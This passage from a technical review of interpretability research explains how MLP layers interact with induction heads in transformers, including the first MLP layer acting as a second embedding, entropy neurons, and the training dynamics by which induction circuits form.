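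These heads move no information between positions, since they attend only to their own position and a token that contributes nothing. They also don't make an MLP layer easier to understand. Huben and Morris hoped that their result would let researchers apply methods for attention-only models to models with MLP layers. But path expansion holds the attention patterns fixed, and in the converted model the pattern of an imitating head contains the neuron's nonlinearity, which is what made MLP layers difficult to analyze. The conversion also increases the number of paths. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, converting both MLP layers would raise the number of paths through a pair of heads from 144 to about 9.6 million.

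## What MLP layers add to matching and copying

An induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, then copies from the position with the best match. MLP layers can change the vectors the head compares and act on what it copies. Much of the evidence on both effects comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional vector at each position.

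### The first MLP layer as a second embedding

In GPT-2 small, every token's vector passes through the first attention layer and the first MLP layer before any second-layer head uses it. Researchers often describe this MLP layer as a second embedding, because its output at a position seems to depend mostly on the token there. If so, later heads compare and copy a processed version of each token along with the raw embedding. The MLP layer probably acts this way because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. The raw embedding has to serve both purposes, and the MLP layer can supply a version that suits the later heads better.

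Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finds the right name in the sentence about Mary and John described earlier. In the intact model, the logit of the right name is on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1. When they replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, the model favoured the wrong name, "John". Replacing the output of any other single MLP layer in this way had little effect, but replacing the outputs of all eleven later MLP layers at once brought the difference to −1.1, or odds of 3 to 1 for the wrong name.

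Removing the first MLP layer's output leaves the raw embeddings of both names in the residual stream. If the later heads could work from those embeddings alone, the model should still have preferred "Mary". It did not, so the heads evidently depend on something the MLP layer adds.

The first MLP layer may do more than act as a second embedding. Two heads in the first attention layer attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated name, though one does so only loosely. Because these heads act before the MLP layer, it can combine a name with the information that the name has occurred before. The sentences used for the average contain no repeated name, so replacing the layer's output with that average erases this information too. A model that copied names without detecting repetition would probably favour "John", which occurs twice. This could explain why the difference became negative and did not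 just shrink to zero. A cleaner test would replace the layer's output at each position with what it computes for that token alone. If the later heads still worked normally, it would be accurate to describe the layer as a second embedding.

The result for the eleven later layers is harder to interpret. No single layer matters much, which could mean that the layers can substitute for one another or that each contributes a little. Removing nearly all the MLP layers also harms a model's performance in general, so the result does not show that they do anything specific to this task.

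#### What the heads copy

To measure copying in the same study, Wang, Variengien and colleagues applied a head's OV matrix, the final layer normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer. They then counted how often the name was among the top five logits. The three heads that do most of the copying scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues instead multiplied the raw embeddings by the OV matrix and the unembedding.

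The weight-based tests for induction heads could change in the same way. One would run each token through the first layer on its own, collect the resulting vectors in a matrix, and use that matrix in place of the embedding matrix W_E. A head that seems not to match or copy when tested with W_E might do so when tested with the new matrix. This works only to the extent that the first MLP layer's output depends on the token and not on its context.

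#### What reaches the keys

GPT-2 small has previous-token heads in its third and fifth layers that affect the keys of induction heads in its sixth and seventh layers. Both previous-token heads therefore copy vectors that the first MLP layer has processed. At least one more MLP layer lies between each previous-token head and the induction heads.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues established these connections with a version of path patching that freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLP layers along the way. The experiment shows that information from the previous-token heads reaches the keys, but not whether it gets there directly, as in the attention-only account, or through MLP neurons.

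Attention-only models also process tokens before matching them, as the first-layer heads in Redwood's two-layer model did. But once the attention pattern is fixed, a head can only apply a matrix to a token's vector, whereas an MLP layer can compute a nonlinear function of it.

### Matching by general similarity

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models complete patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* are similar but not identical to A and B. Such a head needs a measure of similarity, and the only one the QK circuit can compute is a bilinear form, which multiplies each entry of the query-side vector by each entry of the key-side vector and sums the products with fixed weights.

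#### An example with one feature

Suppose each token has a single relevant feature, a whole number from −2 to 2, and two tokens should match when their numbers have the same absolute value. Let *u* be the feature of the current token and *v* the feature of the token before an earlier position. A head that compares the features directly can only compute the score *w·u·v*, where *w* is a fixed weight. The score is *w* for the pair (1, 1) and −*w* for the pair (1, −1). These are equal only if *w* is 0, and then every pair has the same score.

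Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because ReLU(*u*) + ReLU(−*u*) = |*u*|. If an MLP layer computes |*u*| and |*v*| before the head acts, the product |*u*|·|*v*| gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score.

This score does not work well when there are several sizes, because a token with feature 1 would score higher with a 2 than with another 1. The score 2|*u*||*v*| − *v*² fixes this because it equals *u*² − (|*u*| − |*v*|)², which for a given *u* is highest when the sizes agree. The key now needs *v*² as well as |*v*|. For these five numbers, *v*² = |*v*| + 2ReLU(*v* − 1) + 2ReLU(−*v* − 1), which takes two more neurons.

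In the table below, the current token has *u* = −1 and the text has four earlier positions to choose from. Both scores use a factor of 4.

| Feature *v* before the position | Plain product, 4*uv* | Attention | With neurons, 4(2\|*u*\|\|*v*\| − *v*²) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | below 0.01% | 4 | 94.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 2 | −8 | below 0.01% | 0 | 1.7% |
| −2 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 | 1.7% |

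With the plain product, nearly all the attention goes to −2, and reversing the sign of *w* would move it to 2. For a fixed *u*, the product is linear in *v*, so it is always highest at one end of the range and never at 1 or −1 when 2 and −2 are available.

The order of the layers affects how many neurons this takes. In a two-layer model, the MLP layer acts after the previous-token head, so it has to process the current token and the copy of the previous token separately, with two neurons for *u* and four for *v*. In a deeper model, an early MLP layer can process each token once and a previous-token head in a later layer can copy the processed features, so four neurons are enough for both uses. The positions of the heads in GPT-2 small allow the four-neuron arrangement.

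#### The general theorem

Wang, Yu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with MLP layers can match tokens using a much wider range of similarity functions. Theorem 3.4 replaces the score *x*_Lᵀ W⋆ *x*ₛ₋₁ in their basic definition of induction with a general function *g*(*x*_L, *x*ₛ₋₁), which can also compare several preceding tokens at once.

The proof rests on splitting *g* into a sum of products,

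*g*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ σₖ φₖ(*u*) ψₖ(*v*).

This extends the singular value decomposition from matrices to functions. Each φₖ depends only on the query side and each ψₖ only on the key side. The size score above is the sum of two such products, |*u*| times 2|*v*| and 1 times −*v*².

The transformer then computes the match in three steps:

1. The heads in the first layer copy the preceding tokens into each position.
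2. The first MLP layer approximates the first *K* of the functions φₖ and ψₖ, using *M*/2*K* of its *M* neurons for each.
3. The head in the second layer uses the φ values as its query and the ψ values as its keys, weighted by σₖ. Its dot product adds up the terms, which gives an approximation of *g*.

A larger *K* includes more terms of the sum but leaves fewer neurons to approximate each function. After choosing the best *K*, Wang, Yu and colleagues get an error of at most

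*A*(*C*/*H*)^*q* + *B* · *L*^(1/(1+2α)) / *M*^(α/(1+3α)).

Here *H* is the number of heads in the first layer, *L* is the length of the text, and *q* is any positive whole number. *C* grows with *q*² and with the number of tokens matched, while *A* and *B* depend only on *g*. α sets how quickly the terms of the sum must shrink, with σₖ falling at least as fast as 1/*k*^(1+α). The theorem also requires the functions φₖ and ψₖ to be bounded, smooth and easy for a small network to approximate.

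The first term is the error from copying the preceding tokens, and more heads reduce it. The second is the error in the similarity function, and more neurons reduce it. If α is 1, the second term is *B* · *L*^(1/3)/*M*^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many neurons. Even for a very large α, halving it takes about 8 times as many. The term also grows with the length of the text, because the proof adds up the error from the omitted terms over all earlier positions. With α = 1, keeping the term the same when the length doubles takes about 2.5 times as many neurons.

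The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For α = 1, a text of 512 tokens and 3,072 neurons, the second term is about 1.07*B*. A transformer that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 in the setting of the theorem, so the bound is uninformative at this size unless *B* is well below 1. The theorem also bounds only the average error over random texts, whereas the theorem for the plain induction head bounds the error on every text and does not depend on length. An upper bound can be far from the actual error, so trained models may need many fewer neurons than the bound suggests. Theorem 3.4 doesn't establish whether training finds such a solution, and the paper's theoretical analysis of training leaves out MLP layers.

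#### When the neurons are unnecessary

The one-feature example works because the head receives only a number for each token. If each token had its own one-hot vector, a head could match by size without any neurons. A matrix *S* with a row and a column for each of the five tokens, and a 4 wherever two tokens have the same size, gives tokens *a* and *b* the score *e*ₐᵀ*Se*_b = *S*_ab. Any table of pairwise similarities between tokens can be written as a bilinear form this way.

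Wang, Yu and colleagues motivate general similarity by saying it would let a model match synonyms and antonyms. But matching antonyms does not in itself require MLP layers, because a table can give a high score to "hot" and "cold" as easily as to "hot" and "warm".

Neurons become useful when the vectors are compressed. A table for the whole vocabulary has far more entries than a head has weights, and each head in GPT-2 small compares only 64-dimensional queries and keys, so there are many tables that a head can't represent. An MLP layer can compute features that make better use of those 64 dimensions, as in the example with sizes, but it doesn't add more dimensions.

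MLP layers are also useful when the match depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose a head should treat "very good" and "not bad" as similar to "good", but not "very bad" or "not good". Let *p* be 1 for "very" and −1 for "not", and let *q* be 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". A head that scores the two words separately computes *ap* + *bq* for some weights *a* and *b*. The two phrases that should match score *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, which add up to 0. The scores of the other two also add up to 0, so no weights can put both matching phrases above both of the others.

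A table of single words doesn't help here, because the similarity depends on both words. But once a previous-token head has put information about both words at the same position, ReLU(*p* + *q*) + ReLU(−*p* − *q*) equals 2 for the phrases that should match and 0 for the others. These are the same two neurons as before, applied to a sum of two features.

### After the copy

An attention-only model essentially just adds an induction head's contribution to the others. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that a transformer with MLP layers could use a general nonlinear function to combine an induction prediction with one based on the last few tokens, for example by ignoring the induction prediction in some contexts. They leave how a model would learn to do this to future work.

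#### Neurons that lower confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which change how confident a model is with little effect on which token it ranks first. Entropy measures how spread out the token probabilities are and is 0 when one token has all the probability.

The entropy neurons work through layer normalization. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix maps a 768-dimensional vector to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. This makes the vector longer, so layer normalization scales it down more, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

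The hand-built induction model that predicted B after A B C A gave logits of 4.74 for B, 0.17 for A and 0.09 for C. If a neuron doubled the length of the final vector in this way, the logits would halve. The tokens would keep the same ranking, but the probability of B would fall from 98% to 83%.

| Next token | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| B, as induction predicts | 0.02 | 0.18 |
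| C, against the prediction | 4.67 | 2.51 |

If the next token is always either B or C, the neuron lowers the average loss when the pattern breaks more than about 7% of the time.

To check that trained neurons work like this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss, with and without letting the normalization respond. In GPT-2 small, letting it respond made a large difference for six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, enlarged the set of ignored directions in a Pythia model, so differences in training may explain some of the variation between models.

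#### What happens on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages of web text, each repeated once. During the repetition, the model's loss and entropy fell, as expected from induction, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, had by far the largest effect. When the researchers capped its activity at its average from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%. In the intact model, the neuron thus limits the confidence the model gains from the repetition.

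The 70% drop was from an entropy that was already low, and caution helps least when text repeats exactly. The researchers therefore also tested 1,000 natural texts that contain a repeated run of six tokens, where limiting the same neuron lowered the entropy by up to 20%. On ordinary text, removing the neuron's extra activity showed the same trade-off as the toy example, slightly reducing the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly but raising it where the model was confidently wrong.

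A related neuron, number 2870 in the same layer, also raises the entropy and is active mainly during the first few tokens of a repetition. Raising the entropy makes the most sense at the start, when a single matching token is weak evidence, as with "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter paragraph.

#### How the signal reaches the neurons

To find out whether induction heads cause this, Stolfo and colleagues forced the three strongest ones in GPT-2 small to attend only to the first token of the text, as they tend to do when nothing matches. Doing this to one head in the sixth layer lowered the average activity of neuron 2378 from about 9 to 4. Blocking either of the other two alone had little effect, but blocking all three brought the activity close to its level before the repetition. Blocking comparable heads that are not induction heads had little effect.

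The neuron's activity barely depends on which token the head copied. Replacing the strongest head's output with its average output during repetition removes information about specific tokens, but it lowered the activity only from about 9 to 8. This suggests that the head also writes a general signal that a repetition is under way, and that the neuron responds to it.

The induction heads seem to act on most of the entropy neurons indirectly. The researchers measured how much each earlier component directly raises or lowers a neuron's activation. Only neuron 2870 received a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. For the other five, the heads' direct contribution was often in the opposite direction from the actual change. The strongest direct contributions came from one head in the last layer and from MLP layers 9 to 11. These components may convert the induction heads' output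 into a signal that activates the entropy neurons.

The route also needs more than the induction heads. Adding their average signal to the first copy of a passage, where nothing has repeated yet, had little effect on the neurons. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later layers may combine the induction signal with one from heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, and respond only when both are present. An MLP layer is well suited to combining signals this way, but the researchers did not test this part of the circuit. They also tested the causal link between heads and neurons only in GPT-2 small. In LLaMA2 7B, they found only that entropy neurons are among the last-layer neurons whose activity changes most during repetition.

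This chain makes the effect of removing induction heads harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. Removing a head stops its copying but also reduces the activity of the neurons that held back the prediction, so the measured loss combines both effects.

#### Other ways to adjust confidence

MLP layers also contain neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. In Pythia 410M, four of the six such neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined became more active on repeated passages. Limiting the activity of three of them raised the entropy of the model's predictions, so these three make the model more confident during repetition. One of the three lowers confidence on ordinary text. The researchers see the opposing effects as parts of a balance between several mechanisms, but they don't explain why this neuron's effect reverses.

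Attention heads can also limit a model's confidence. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name they attend to, and on repeated random tokens they lower the logit of the correct next token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculate that such heads reduce the loss when the model is wrong. An attention-only model could therefore limit its confidence in induction, either with such heads or by writing into directions that the unembedding ignores. MLP layers make it easier to apply the limit selectively, for example only at the start of a repetition.

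### Removing heads from a large model

These examples concern individual components, and most come from a small model. An older study, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), instead removed attention heads in groups from OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters. The researchers ranked the heads by their importance for each of a set of language tasks, separately for prompts with zero, one and five worked examples. They then removed the least important 10% of the heads, measured accuracy again, and repeated this until few were left.

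Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. On two tasks, accuracy without examples rose after that many removals. The rest of the model, including the MLP layers, stayed in place, so a minority of the heads together with the MLP layers can do most of what these tasks require.

This does not mean that 70% of the heads in OPT-66B are useless. The ranking differs by task, so a head that is unimportant for one task may be essential for another, or for predicting ordinary text. A backup head would also rank low while the head it can replace still works. On one reading-comprehension task, the full model was already inaccurate, so removing heads could not reduce accuracy much. The experiment also doesn't distinguish tasks where the remaining heads do all the copying from tasks where the MLP layers supply the answer from what they learned in training.

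## How the circuit forms in training, and what MLP layers change

Each part of the induction circuit is useful only when the other parts already work. The information that a previous-token head copies does little to reduce the loss until a later head uses it to match prefixes, and the later head can't match prefixes without it. This dependence, which exists with or without MLP layers, largely explains why the circuit forms abruptly. Nearly all the detailed work on formation uses attention-only models, so researchers know much less about how MLP layers affect the process than about why it is abrupt.

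### Three parts that depend on one another

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that weight. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show how this can produce a sudden change. Suppose a model must learn three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1, and its loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². (The paper's version uses vectors.) Training then increases *a* at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), and *b* and *c* at corresponding rates, so each number hardly changes while the other two are small.

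If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is only 0.01. After about 8.1 units of time, each number has reached 0.5 and the loss has fallen by just 23%. In the next 1.4 units, the loss drops to 7% of its starting value. If the numbers start at 0.01 instead, the first stage takes about 98 units, but the second still takes 1.4. If *b* and *c* start at their final value of 1, the loss starts falling immediately and halves within 0.35 units.

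To test whether the induction circuit behaves like this product, Singh and colleagues trained models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again, as in A 0 B 1 A. The model has to output the label that followed that image. Labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. Accuracy first stalls at about 50%, because the model limits its answers to the two labels in the sequence, out of five possible, but picks between them no better than chance. Accuracy then jumps to 99.99% as induction heads form.

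The researchers then repeated the training for a model with a single induction head while clamping parts of the circuit. Clamping means fixing some of the model's internal values at what a working circuit would produce.

| What the model had from the start | What it still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
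| A perfect previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's complete output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 updates |
| The copying step | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| The previous-token head and the copying step | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
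| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth curve |

The phase change disappears only when a single part of the circuit is left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the attended token to the output. Most earlier work focused on the first two and assumed copying was easy.

The three parts also respond differently to the training data. With more image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. With more labels, copying took much longer but matching did not. Either increase delayed the phase change in the full model. The researchers suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might form induction heads later, because it has more tokens to copy, but they did not train language models to test this.

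A model can form the circuit with few heads, but it does so faster with more. Each of the eight second-layer heads learned to solve the task when it was the only one active, but later in training than the full model did. But the task is much simpler than language and has only one good solution. A language model lowers its loss in many ways at once, and some of these compete with induction.

### Simpler uses of the context come first

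Singh and colleagues' model learned to narrow its answer to the two labels in the text before it learned to match anything. Other studies also find this intermediate stage, in which a model uses the earlier tokens but ignores their order.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences made from two to eight distinct symbols. Each sequence comes from a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain's probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. Early in training, the model gives every symbol the same probability. Later it predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has appeared in the sequence, and finally in proportion to how often it has followed the current symbol.

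The last two stages can give opposite answers. In A B A A B A, four of the six symbols are A, so the second stage favours A by two to one. But the three earlier As were followed by B, A and B, so the third stage favours B by two to one. An induction head that spreads its attention over all the matches gives the third stage's answer. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that learning the simpler rule may delay learning the better one. Once a model predicts fairly well from overall frequencies, starting to match improves its predictions less.

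#### From a fixed rule to induction

Wang, Yu and colleagues also analysed how a two-layer transformer learns a task with two parts. One part is a 4-gram rule, which predicts the next token from the last three. Here the rule simply repeats the token two places before the last one, so a head can follow it using position alone. The other part needs induction. The model has one head in its first layer, two in its second and no MLP layers. Training goes through four phases:

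1. The model learns at least 99% of the 4-gram part and at most 1% of the induction part.
2. Progress on induction stalls.
3. The induction head emerges, and 99% of the induction part is in place by the end of this phase.
4. Both errors shrink towards zero.

The stall has two causes. First, the strength of a match is the product of a query weight and a key weight. Both start small and each grows in proportion to the other, so they grow exponentially from almost nothing. The head for the 4-gram rule depends on a single position weight, which grows at a normal speed from the beginning. Second, the induction part makes up a small share of the initial loss, and that share shrinks as the text gets longer, so improving it early lowers the loss only slightly.

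The length of the stall is proportional to (1 + α)²·*L*·ln(1/σ)/*w*², where α is the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part, *L* is the length of the text, σ is the initial size of the weights, and *w* sets how sharply the ideal induction head matches. Doubling the length of the text doubles the stall. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 also doubles it, because ln(1/σ) doubles.

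In this proof, the first layer trains alone until its head attends only to the previous token, and then the second layer trains with the first one fixed. The stall in the second layer's training therefore can't come from the lack of a previous-token head. This agrees with the clamping experiments, where a phase change remained even when the model had the previous-token head's output from the start.

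#### The order in which the parts form

In ordinary training, all the layers change together. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this case using a model with two attention layers and one head in each. They left out MLP layers because the task does not need them. The model sees *N* pairs of items and labels and has to give the label of one of the items.

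The simplified model has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vector for an item. With *D* = 100, that is 280,000 weights. Under certain assumptions, 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the value of *D*. The proof relies on symmetry. If the weights start at zero and the data look the same after any rotation, no direction is special, and training can only scale a few fixed patterns up or down. The proof also assumes that every update uses the entire data distribution. Language doesn't have rotational symmetry because its tokens differ in frequency and meaning, so the figure of 19 is specific to this set-up.

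In a trained model, three of the 19 numbers ended up much larger than the rest. Together they form the induction circuit. One controls the previous-token attention in the first layer, another controls the matching in the second layer, and the third controls the copying of the attended label to the output.

When the researchers let only these three numbers change, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so changing the other 16 did not help it form.

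The output number grows first, the matching number second and the previous-token number last, which is the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. Before training, both heads spread their attention evenly, so the second head writes an average of the context. The right label makes up about 1/*N* of this average, which is enough that sending it to the output helps. The matching number grows next, but slowly, because its gradient contains the factor 1/*N* twice, once for each untrained head. By the time the previous-token number starts to grow, the other two are large and its gradient is strong.

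The time until the induction head forms is therefore proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. This result also assumes that only the three numbers change, that the vectors for items and labels are orthogonal, and that the question is always about the last pair. Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic growth in experiments.

Their account helps explain why supplying the previous-token attention pattern made so little difference in the clamping experiments. If that pattern forms last and quickly, supplying it early saves little training time. Supplying it should help more in long texts, where an untrained first head gives a weaker signal, but those experiments used texts with only two pairs.

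#### Whether a previous-token head can form abruptly by itself

The clamping experiments suggest that matching and copying each develop smoothly when the rest of the circuit is in place. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, 2026) studied the remaining part, the previous-token head. Their model is a single attention layer with no MLP, and its task is to output the previous token at every position.

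A Bayesian analysis gives the most probable attention pattern after a given number of training sequences. With ordinary softmax attention, this pattern jumps from covering most of the context to picking out the previous token. In one example, the jump happens at about 300 sequences, and the loss drops sharply at the same point. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, because two separate solutions exist and the better one changes suddenly, as when water freezes. With linear attention, a common simplification that leaves out the softmax, the model first learns to attend to everything equally and then moves gradually to the previous token.

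The result suggests that the softmax, as well as the interaction between heads, contributes to the abruptness. However, the jump occurs as the amount of data increases, not during a single training run. Lavie and colleagues checked their prediction by training models with a standard optimizer, and the results broadly matched it. They also gave the model the correct output at every position. A language model is not given this and has to learn that copying the previous token is useful.

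#### On ordinary text

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each and 3 million parameters as it trained on ordinary text. It has two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. For each head, they measured how changes in its weights that raise the overall loss affect the loss on a particular token. This gives every token a profile across the 16 heads. At step 900, tokens of different kinds had similar profiles. Later, as the induction circuit formed, the profiles of tokens that complete a repeated pair separated from the others.

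The circuit formed during two of the five stages into which the researchers divide training. The second of these alone lasted from step 9,000 to step 17,500 of 50,000, so the change in this model took at least 8,500 steps and was abrupt only in a relative sense. Three more runs, each with different initial weights and a different data order, developed very similarly. This makes conclusions from single runs somewhat more trustworthy, at least for attention-only models of this size.

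### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads emerge in models with MLP layers. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and also studied six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and found the point in training where it began to rise steeply.

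Two training settings predict this point well. One is the batch size *B*, the number of texts the model sees before each update of its weights. The other is the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each text. The number of updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62).

The table shows what the formula gives for four settings, the last of which is that of the Pythia models.

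| Texts per update | Tokens per text | Updates until emergence | Tokens until emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Updates that use more tokens are more informative, so the model needs fewer of them. But the number of updates falls by less than the tokens per update rise, so the total number of tokens increases. The predictions correlate with the measured points at 0.986, and repeating six of the settings with three random starts each gave very similar timing.

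The formula leaves out model size because adding it to the regression made no significant difference. Its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, even though the models differed more than a hundredfold in size.

#### Longer texts

Muşat and colleagues found that longer texts delay the induction head, but here they make it form earlier. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a study of a recall task. They suggest that longer texts make the right earlier token harder to find, but also put more tokens into each update and contain more repeated pairs. In language, the last two effects seem to outweigh the first.

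According to the formula, doubling text length cuts the number of updates by 35% but raises the number of tokens by 30%. In the proof, each update uses the entire data distribution, so longer texts can't make an update more informative, and only the difficulty of finding the right token remains.

#### Repetition in the training text

When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of texts containing repeated pairs, induction heads became weaker, but when they emerged did not change significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of the web data and controlled the frequency with which a token A appears again after an earlier A B, and the reliability, which is the probability that B then follows again.

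When a token A had earlier been followed by B, induction heads formed only if A recurred often enough and B followed it again reliably enough. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. According to the fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are repeated As, B has to follow about 37% of the time. If only 1% are, B has to follow about 89% of the time. The experiment used two-layer models with MLP layers, and the boundary might be different without MLP layers.

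#### The limits of the formula

The result for model size only partly answers the question about MLP layers, because Aoyama and colleagues did not vary the MLP layers separately. In every GPT-2 model they trained, the MLP layers expand the vectors fourfold. The smallest model has two MLP layers with about 9 million weights in total, and the largest has 24 with about 200 million, yet this difference had no measurable effect on when induction heads formed. But the larger models also have more attention layers. If MLP layers delayed the circuit and additional attention layers brought it forward, the two effects could cancel.

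The formula also covers only some of the settings that affect timing. For a batch of about a million tokens, as in the paired runs of Olsson and colleagues, it puts the phase change at 0.4 to 0.75 billion tokens for texts of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw the change begin after at least a billion. Their slower learning-rate warm-up, different training text or different way of dating the change might explain the gap. The gap doesn't undermine the comparison within the GPT-2 series, but the training recipe can evidently shift the timing by a factor of two or more.

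### Stored associations and the circuit

An MLP layer can change when the induction circuit forms, even if it plays no part in the circuit, because it can predict some of the same tokens from associations learned in training. When a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − *p*. Suppose the text repeats a pair such as "Barack Obama". If the model has no stored association and gives "Obama" a probability of 1%, the magnitude is 0.99. If an MLP layer has stored the pair and the model already gives "Obama" 90%, the magnitude is only 0.1, so the induction circuit gets about a tenth as much training signal from that token.

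The effect should be much weaker for rare names, which the model has no chance to memorize. Text contains both rare and common names, so stored associations could slow the circuit's formation without preventing it. This also applies to attention-only models, because they store word pairs and skip-trigrams. MLP layers would add more stored knowledge, particularly facts that depend on combinations of tokens.

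#### Word pairs before induction

*Birth of a Transformer*, by Bietti and colleagues, uses training texts that separate the two kinds of prediction. Most tokens follow word-pair statistics that are the same in every text. Certain trigger tokens are each followed by the same token throughout a text, but that token changes from one text to the next, so the model can predict it only from the context. The model learned the word-pair statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly.

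Bietti and colleagues' simplified model replaces an MLP layer with a single matrix that can store word pairs. The matrix is linear, so it can't do the nonlinear processing for which MLP layers are most useful. They also proved that an induction head can appear after three gradient steps, one for each part of the circuit, starting with the output and ending with the previous-token head. Muşat and colleagues later found the same order in a model where all the parts train together.

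*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2025) compares the two kinds of layer more directly. In a controlled synthetic setting, MLP layers tended to learn simple associations such as word pairs, while attention layers concentrated on using the context. This supports the idea that MLP layers store much of what the model learns, but it doesn't show that they delay the formation of induction heads. If MLP layers learn the word pairs, the heads might even specialize sooner.

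#### Competition for the same prediction

The two kinds of learning compete more strongly when either one could solve the whole task. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, where the models could predict a label by memorizing it for each image or by finding it in the context. The models relied more on the context when the same images appeared in clusters, when images of one class varied more, and when labels changed from sequence to sequence. Both kinds of learning reached high levels only when the classes followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, similar to word frequencies in natural language.

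Gautam Reddy reproduced these effects in 2023 in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*, using a network with two attention layers followed by an MLP that produces the label. An induction head emerges abruptly and then competes with in-weights learning. Reddy traces the abruptness to a chain of operations that the network has to learn one after another, which he describes with three parameters. According to Muşat and colleagues, these parameters correspond exactly to the three numbers that govern their own model.

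Reddy's network is one of the few in this research that includes a real MLP, and the circuit still forms abruptly. The MLP comes after both attention layers, so it can store labels and process what the heads have copied, but it can't change what the induction head compares. An ordinary two-layer transformer also has an MLP between the previous-token head and the induction head. Reddy's experiments therefore test how a memorizing MLP competes with the circuit, but not how an MLP between the two heads affects it.

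#### In-context learning that fades

Competition can also remove a skill a model has already learned. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough. Their 2025 paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined why, again with two-layer attention-only models. The model could answer by matching the context, as an induction head does, or by using memorized associations between images and labels.

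In-context learning emerged and later gave way to a strategy that mixes it with memorization. The mixed strategy relies on memorized associations but considers only the labels that appear in the context. It competes with in-context learning but also shares parts of its circuit. In this set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the mixed strategy that later replaced it.

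These models had no MLP layers, so neither the competition nor the fading requires them. The cooperation also matters for judging what MLP layers might do. Components that learn associations can prepare parts that the circuit later uses, so stored associations don't always slow the circuit down.

The fading may have little bearing on language models. Ordinary text constantly introduces names and phrases the model has never seen, and matching the context remains the best way to predict their repetitions. The in-context learning score did not fade in the paired runs of Olsson and colleagues, but those runs included no repeated data and were too short to rule out fading over much longer training.

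### What has been measured about MLP layers and timing

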